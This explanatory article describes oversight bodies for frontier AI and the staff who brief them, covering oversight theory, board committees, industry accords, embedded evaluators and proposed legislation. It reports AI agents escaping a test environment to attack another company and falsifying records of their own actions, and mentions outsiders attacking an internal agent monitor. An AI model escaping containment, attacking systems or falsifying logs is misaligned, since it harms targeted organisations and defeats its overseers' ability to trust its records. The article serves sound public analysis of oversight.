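# Oversight bodies for the most capable AI systems and the staff who brief them

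## What an oversight body does and why it depends on its staff

An oversight body is an institution that examines the developer or operator of an AI system and then acts, or gets others to act, on what it finds. It can be a committee of a company's board, a government agency or a legislature. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An oversight body's decisions are made by its overseers, who may be directors, commissioners, agency heads or legislators. They usually have many other duties and learn about AI largely through briefing staff, who select, summarise and explain information for them.

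Oversight became a pressing matter in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside such environments, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026). Developers were by then asking for outside checks themselves. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to which companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says such a body could be a reasonable answer but warns against letting the parties with the most to gain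 from it design it. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that the alarm from inside the industry should have settled whether government needs to act, leaving only the question of how.

### The four acts of oversight

An oversight body does four things. It learns what a developer's systems do and how the developer runs them, judges whether that is acceptable, decides what should happen, and enforces the decision if the developer resists. This definition follows Selin (2023), who treated oversight as a series of actions rather than a set of institutions in *Keeping tabs on the executive*. She complained that scholars of the US Congress had largely skipped the question of what oversight is. Using her definition, she found that Congress oversaw the executive branch far more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had supposed.

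One institution need not do all four. An external evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safeguards, may do most of the learning while an agency enforces. But an institution that learns and judges but cannot decide or enforce can only advise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, is close to being purely advisory. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, as Baird points out, builds consensus standards and is not a regulator.

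A developer's own safety work can also include all four acts. Its staff test a model, find a fault, and sometimes hold back a release. This work differs from an oversight body's because the executives who would lose from a delay also make the final decision on it, and can overrule the staff. A board committee is a borderline case. It counts as oversight to the extent that its directors can act against management's wishes.

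Learning gets the least public attention of the four acts. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, studied the people within US agencies whose main job is to collect information from firms. He concluded that they administer the law at least as much as the enforcement lawyers, judges and rule writers whom legal scholars usually study. These monitors wield sanctions and influence new rules, yet the public can see almost none of their decisions and courts often cannot review them. A president or an agency director can therefore shrink the function with little notice. His evidence comes from regulation in general, not from AI, where such monitoring has hardly begun.

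### The route of a finding

Suppose a model under test does something its developer did not intend, such as hiding part of its work from the software that grades it. Several people have to relay this information before anyone with power over the developer can respond.

The behaviour has to leave a trace in the developer's logs. Engineers choose what the logs record and how long to keep them, and a capable model may also interfere with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though always on a small scale.

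An employee who notices the behaviour then writes it up for a manager. Either of them can easily soften or delay the finding without acting in bad faith. The employee can describe it as a quirk of the test or wait to see whether it happens again, and a manager with a release date to meet can ask for one more experiment. If the report goes no further, nobody outside will know to ask about it.

An external evaluator can recover some of what the internal report left out, within the limits that the developer sets. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. In the METR investigation, OpenAI chose the dates in scope and excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. It could redact non-public information from the published text, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis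 and tone after OpenAI commented. They disclosed all of this and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their access also grew as they pressed for it, and a visit planned for two days became six, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. Even so, the transcripts were so long and numerous that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

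Their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37. An overseer with an hour for the subject will read neither, so a briefer reduces them to a few pages. The briefer chooses which finding comes first and whether a caveat appears beside the claim or at the end, and may postpone the whole matter to the next meeting. The overseer can then misunderstand the briefing, or understand it and ask for further study. Even a firm decision can have little effect if the order is vague or has no deadline, and the developer that carries out the order also supplies the evidence of its own compliance.

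Small losses add up over such a route. If, for illustration, five people in a row each pass on a finding intact 90% of the time, it arrives intact about 59% of the time. Real losses would not be independent, because several of these people work for the same company and want the same release to go ahead, but the example still suggests why a second route is worth having.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

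McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave the standard names to two ways legislators find out what an agency is doing. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine the agency themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they help citizens and interest groups monitor the agency by giving them access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court and help in organising, and they respond when someone complains.

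Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explains why members of Congress prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take a lot of resources, and most of what they inspect interests no voter. Alarms direct members, who want re-election, to problems their constituents care about, and leave the monitoring to interest groups. On this reasoning, a legislature that seems idle may still have its agencies under control. Magazinnik also gives an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that the relationship is less hierarchical because agencies move first and can use procedure to lock in the outcomes they favour.

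The theory concerns Congress and federal agencies, and it applies only partly to AI. Raising an alarm depends on outsiders noticing a problem. Users of a chatbot can report a dangerous answer, but a model used only inside the company has no outside users to report one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that primarily drove the July attack as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The people best placed to raise an alarm about such a model are the developer's own employees and, once the harm has started, its victims. Internal systems therefore need patrols, carried out by people with the expertise to understand what they find. Such people are scarce because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly gathered in the private sector, as Nguyen and colleagues observe.

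### Formal and real authority

An overseer who receives a finding may still not be the one who makes the decision. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long-standing disagreement among scholars of delegation. Some assumed that expert officials would use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so legislators gave up control by delegating. Others noted how much oversight legislators do and assumed it was enough.

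Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offered a way to say when each side is right. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it goes to whoever has the information. Their model has a superior and a subordinate who choose among projects whose merits neither knows at the start. Each can spend effort on finding out. If the superior learns the facts, she picks what she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes what he likes best and she approves it, because she might do worse by choosing blind. With an overseer as the superior and a briefer as the subordinate, her expected payoff is

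E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the probability that she becomes informed, e the probability that he does, and B the value to her of the best option. The term α, which the paper calls congruence, is the share of B that she can expect from the option he prefers, and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself.

If an overseer masters one issue in five (E = 0.2) and her briefer masters nine in ten (e = 0.9), she makes an informed choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% she signs what he proposes, so he effectively makes the decision. In the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. If α is 0.7, she gets about 70% of the value that full knowledge would have brought her, before subtracting her own effort.

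Overload shifts real authority to subordinates, because an overseer with many subjects has less time for each. Urgency does the same. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the less time a superior has, the more cursory the inquiry. They remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Overseers who first learn about an AI model at the start of a thirty-day review would be in a similar position. Adding overseers may not help. Where several superiors share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others, and where their aims differ, a subordinate can sometimes play them off against one another.

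The relation between an oversight body and a developer has the same structure, though their aims probably differ more. According to the theory, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's tells her less when she can overrule him, because informing her makes her more likely to do so. Stronger powers could therefore make a developer less forthcoming, which is a reason to give an oversight body a right to information as well as the power to issue orders.

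In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who looks into everything discourages her subordinate from searching, because she will so often override what he finds. They confine that result to work where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Where both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, more checking produces better behaviour. Whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run is a question of this second kind, so the result is not a reason for overseers to keep their distance. The analysis that a briefer does for an overseer is mostly open-ended search, so the worry about discouraging effort applies more strongly to that work.

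The basic model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite option always does the superior some good, which is why blind approval makes sense. That is a poor assumption for AI systems that might cause serious harm. A footnote in the paper considers harmful options, and it may be the paper's most useful passage for oversight. If one of the options is harmful, an uninformed superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. This works only if she can verify the evidence and nothing happens without her signature. If the subordinate can go ahead and she can only halt him afterwards, she will do so only when the expected loss outweighs the drawbacks of halting. An overseer whose approval is required for a release therefore has leverage, even when poorly informed, that an overseer who can only order a recall lacks.

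This is a theory of organisations in general, and the original paper acknowledged that systematic evidence was hard to find because real authority is hard to measure.

### Capture and dependence

A captured oversight body serves the interests of those it oversees rather than the public's. The term is used loosely, so Carpenter and Moss (2014) proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as regulation being turned consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees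 of capture. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and agency.

In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will incline to the railroads' view. The letter has been scholars' favourite proof of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, ever since, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture to happen.

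Dependence means relying on the overseen party for money, access, information or future jobs. It can lead to capture but is not the same thing. METR took no fee from OpenAI for its July investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They disclosed that they knew while drafting that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. This shows dependence, but it falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss would require for a finding of capture.

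The strict definition does have a gap. An evaluator who softens a report unprompted, in the hope of being let back in next year, harms the public much as a captured one would, and yet the industry need not have intended or done anything. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, and think false accusations the commoner error. Dependence is easier to establish, because contracts, budgets and employment records reveal it before anything has gone wrong. Several of the questions to put to any oversight body are accordingly about dependence, and the others about knowledge and power:

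- What can it see? It may have access to internal models, full logs and staff, or only to what the developer chooses to show.
- Who pays it, and can the payer stop if the findings are unwelcome?
- Who can dismiss its overseers and its staff, and on what grounds?
- What does it understand without the developer's help?
- Who briefs its overseers, who picked those briefers, and where do they expect to work next?
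- What can it order, and may the developer carry on while it makes up its mind?

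## Company boards, paid auditors and industry-funded bodies

Frontier developers submit voluntarily to most of the outside scrutiny they receive today. Some have given safety duties to board committees or let evaluators into their offices, and the head of one laboratory has proposed a national standards body funded by the industry. These arrangements need no new law, so they can begin within weeks, and a company may show invited outsiders material that it would go to court to keep from a regulator. But the company can usually narrow or end such arrangements.

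### Board committees and trusts

Directors can overrule managers, so a board committee is, on paper, the strongest form of oversight inside a company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 on the condition that the committee keep its power to require safety measures, up to halting a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time.

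In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this is formal authority, and how much of it is real depends on what the committee knows. Directors with other jobs will learn most of what they know from company staff. Agreements that OpenAI signed with outside evaluators in November 2026 add a second source. One of the evaluators is Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything that OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. But the published terms do not require the committee to announce its rulings, so outsiders have little way to tell whether it ever changes a management decision.

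Employees can also write to the committee. Three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, did so in the autumn, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they also addressed to two other internal bodies, they wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. All three have a stake in the dispute. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right about that, its remaining researchers now have a reason to say less to outsiders, and perhaps to directors.

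ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that number is even roughly right, it would be useful to know how many of the incidents reached the committee and what it did about them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company indirectly, by electing members of the board that supervises the chief executive. It does not approve models. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would choose their own successors and elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Its best-known decisions are board appointments, such as that of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. A large enough supermajority of shareholders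 can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The best argument for the trust is that its trustees gain nothing when a model goes on sale early. This independence matters for questions that develop slowly, such as whether the company is drifting from its stated purpose. It matters less for a release three weeks away, because replacing directors takes longer than that and new directors would still depend on management for information.

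### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Others attended the meeting without signing, among them Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The document is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

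1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from getting into technical systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that any problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
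4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The useful part of this design is the link between the third and fourth layers. An auditor who reports to directors gives them a second route for findings, which bypasses management. A company that already has a safety team, a board committee and an outside evaluator could adopt the scheme quickly, which is probably part of why six competitors could agree on it in a single page.

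The accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore picks its own examiner and has a large say in what the examination covers, which makes one company's audit hard to compare with another's. The phrase "as intended" also limits the third layer. If a company intended a control to do little, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended while the model remains dangerous.

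The accord carries no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a fault. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm compares the accord with the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, when models were much less powerful.

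The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could in time produce the missing method. But Crowell & Moring warn that competitors who set standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. If a government body set the standards, the companies would avoid much of this risk.

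OpenAI and Anthropic have given the fullest accounts of their work on the third layer. OpenAI says the evaluators it chose in November support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic announced its plans for outside evaluators before the signing.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. Until this autumn, external evaluators usually worked from outside the developer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it accessed the model through a programming interface under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

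In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing evaluators into the laboratories, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published principles that included time for a developer to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay clearly makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes its decisions.

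Anthropic's first named evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for that work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

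The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become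 more open. The terms therefore seem to be partly a result of bargaining, and an evaluator that Anthropic needed less might have got worse ones.

Other evaluators have worse terms than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. For now, the company can stop SecureBio from publishing a negative review of one of its gravest risks.

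Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This partly provides the free conversation that examiners need. But a bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot ask him to leave. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, also objected that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of examined process behind them. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with this access will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume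 of documents an employee faces. Krell has some interest in larger teams because security firms sell audits, but METR had the same trouble with the volume of transcripts in July.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests or internal use bring out such behaviour, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it.
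- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed access it sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. It takes no fee, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
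- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles a contractor more than an overseer.

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist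 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on Apollo's conversations with employees may be the most damaging. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who is worried about a model but has not told his manager is unlikely to speak up on those terms. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

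This right to describe the limits of the work is the best protection the assessors have. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential to the agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then at least see where the gaps are, which was seldom possible when a company's lawyers approved the whole text.

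Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If one of them behaved as the July prototype did, the board committee would read about it but the public would not.

Thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the programme because the organisations are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

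There is some evidence that invited outsiders find what insiders miss. In a separate exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published in October. Their work took less time than any of the November pilots that have set dates will take. The exercise shows that outsiders can find weaknesses quickly when they have access to the right system, but it is a single case, and finding weaknesses is easier than certifying that none remain.

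No embedded evaluator at either company has a published right to delay a release. They can publish, within the limits described, and at OpenAI they can appeal to the board committee. The directors then decide whether to stop the release.

### An industry-funded standards body

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July would eventually move that decision outside the company. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Brokerages that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

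Hassabis's body would start without such powers. Developers would voluntarily submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous capabilities, including cyber, biological and deceptive ones. It would work with government agencies and laboratories where national security was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that companies would also be encouraged to fund safety research and publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", as SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. He wants a board of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

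An industry-funded body could pay for scarce experts whom a government agency struggles to hire. Starting with voluntary review would also let the body learn how to test before anyone's business depended on the result. If review then became compulsory, the body would gain leverage because companies would need its approval to release a system.

Other developers want a regulator that can block releases from its first day. Amodei favours a federal agency with this power, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The disagreement with Hassabis is partly about trust in government and partly about timing. Under Hassabis's plan, someone has to declare the tests good enough before they become binding, and if the companies have a strong influence on that judgement, they can delay their own regulation by asking for better science. They would have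 plausible grounds, since Nguyen and colleagues write that frontier assessment has no settled science, that its results carry unreported uncertainty, and that a one-time certificate doesn't work for a system that keeps changing. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state that its early verdicts are provisional.

Thirty days is also short. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will last four months and Transluce's six weeks, even though both cover only selected questions at one company. A standards body could shorten the work with prepared tests, but only for dangers it already knew how to test for.

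A review timed to a release also misses earlier internal use, which can last for months, and never happens if the company doesn't release the model. The thirty-day review would not have covered the prototype behind the July attack. Nguyen and colleagues propose writing multiyear funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would also spend industry money on shared testing equipment rather than on defining "safe" and "tested". FINRA's own safeguard is a board with more public governors than industry ones, although critics worry that the public governors can have conflicts of interest too.

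FINRA is not a useful precedent for handling secrets, because its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would routinely produce such information and become a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They expect official secrecy to spread without such rules, and the public would then learn little from a body created partly to reassure it.

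Hassabis told Axios in July that his talks with the administration had been very positive. He hoped the body would be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. The accord Trump signed in September does not create such a body and leaves standards to meetings of the companies. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming members or explaining how it would work. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

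## Government agencies and licensed private verifiers

Most government testing of frontier models is still voluntary. The American and British testing offices examine only what developers agree to show them, and developers can withdraw. The European Commission and some American states have binding powers. A bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create binding federal powers but leave most of the examining to private organisations licensed by the government.

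### Testing by agreement

CAISI cannot demand a model, search a company's records or delay a release. Congress has never formally authorised the office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rebranded the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it its present purpose. A later secretary could change its name and purpose again just as easily.

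In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to approve the money separately. Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of the AI bills that the committee cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

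CAISI also shares this work with the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to thirty days before a wider release. The order covers models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold and expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement, as Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) explains. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work on the classified tests. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group, may decide what each agency does, but it does not examine models itself.

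The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has more resources but no more power. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget and priorities. Ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the American office's name.

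A government without a frontier AI law can still use other powers to restrict AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The federal government had no settled procedure for deciding when to take a model off the market.

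### Binding powers in Europe and the states

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these providers' duties under the AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote AI research and industry rather than supervise providers.

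A scientific panel of up to sixty independent experts advises the office. Its members can send a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. This gives outside scientists a formal way to start an inquiry. CAISI and UK AISI have no such mechanism. The Commission still decides how to respond to an alert, and the commissioners have other interests to consider, including trade with the United States.

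American states have moved faster than Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also puts an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. According to Mondaq, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models.

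California's SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was optional, so the bill relied on developers wanting to avoid liability. A third California bill, AB 1405, required auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct.

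### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into smaller bills, and on 23 July they introduced the part about catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
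| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an annual audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed private verifier for continuing assessment |

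A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, which requires neither an audit nor a verifier. This is odd given the bill's emphasis on internal use.

The official who runs the scheme also cannot lower the thresholds, only raise them, even though the bill requires her to take account of advances in efficiency. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, she will need to lower the 10²⁶ figure but won't have the power to do so.

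### Audits and verifiers

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. That check alone would let a developer pass by promising little, as the White House Accord does. The bill reduces this problem by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

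For very large developers, an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, also judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with the technology. An IVO has a right to see unredacted records and to access staff and systems, subject to narrowly tailored security rules, and its reports must describe any material limit on what it could see. Its work covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the July attack.

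The IVO reports at least every six months and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have no such channel for reporting to a regulator. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

What counts as good enough is less satisfactory. The bill asks whether safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One way to write this is

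B > p·L

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. If a model should bring $200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model passes so long as the probability is below 2%. An IVO would have to forecast a product's economic value, which safety testers are not trained to do, and the developer's own projections would be the obvious place to look. Nor does the test require that the people exposed to the risk receive any of the benefit.

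The July text also does not plainly require a developer to make the corrections recommended in a bad report. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, and the IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The government receives this opinion within 30 days of the original report. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for misrepresenting its response, but an honest but inadequate response seems to break no rule. Unless the danger is imminent, the government can then only publicize the problem and try to persuade the developer to fix it.

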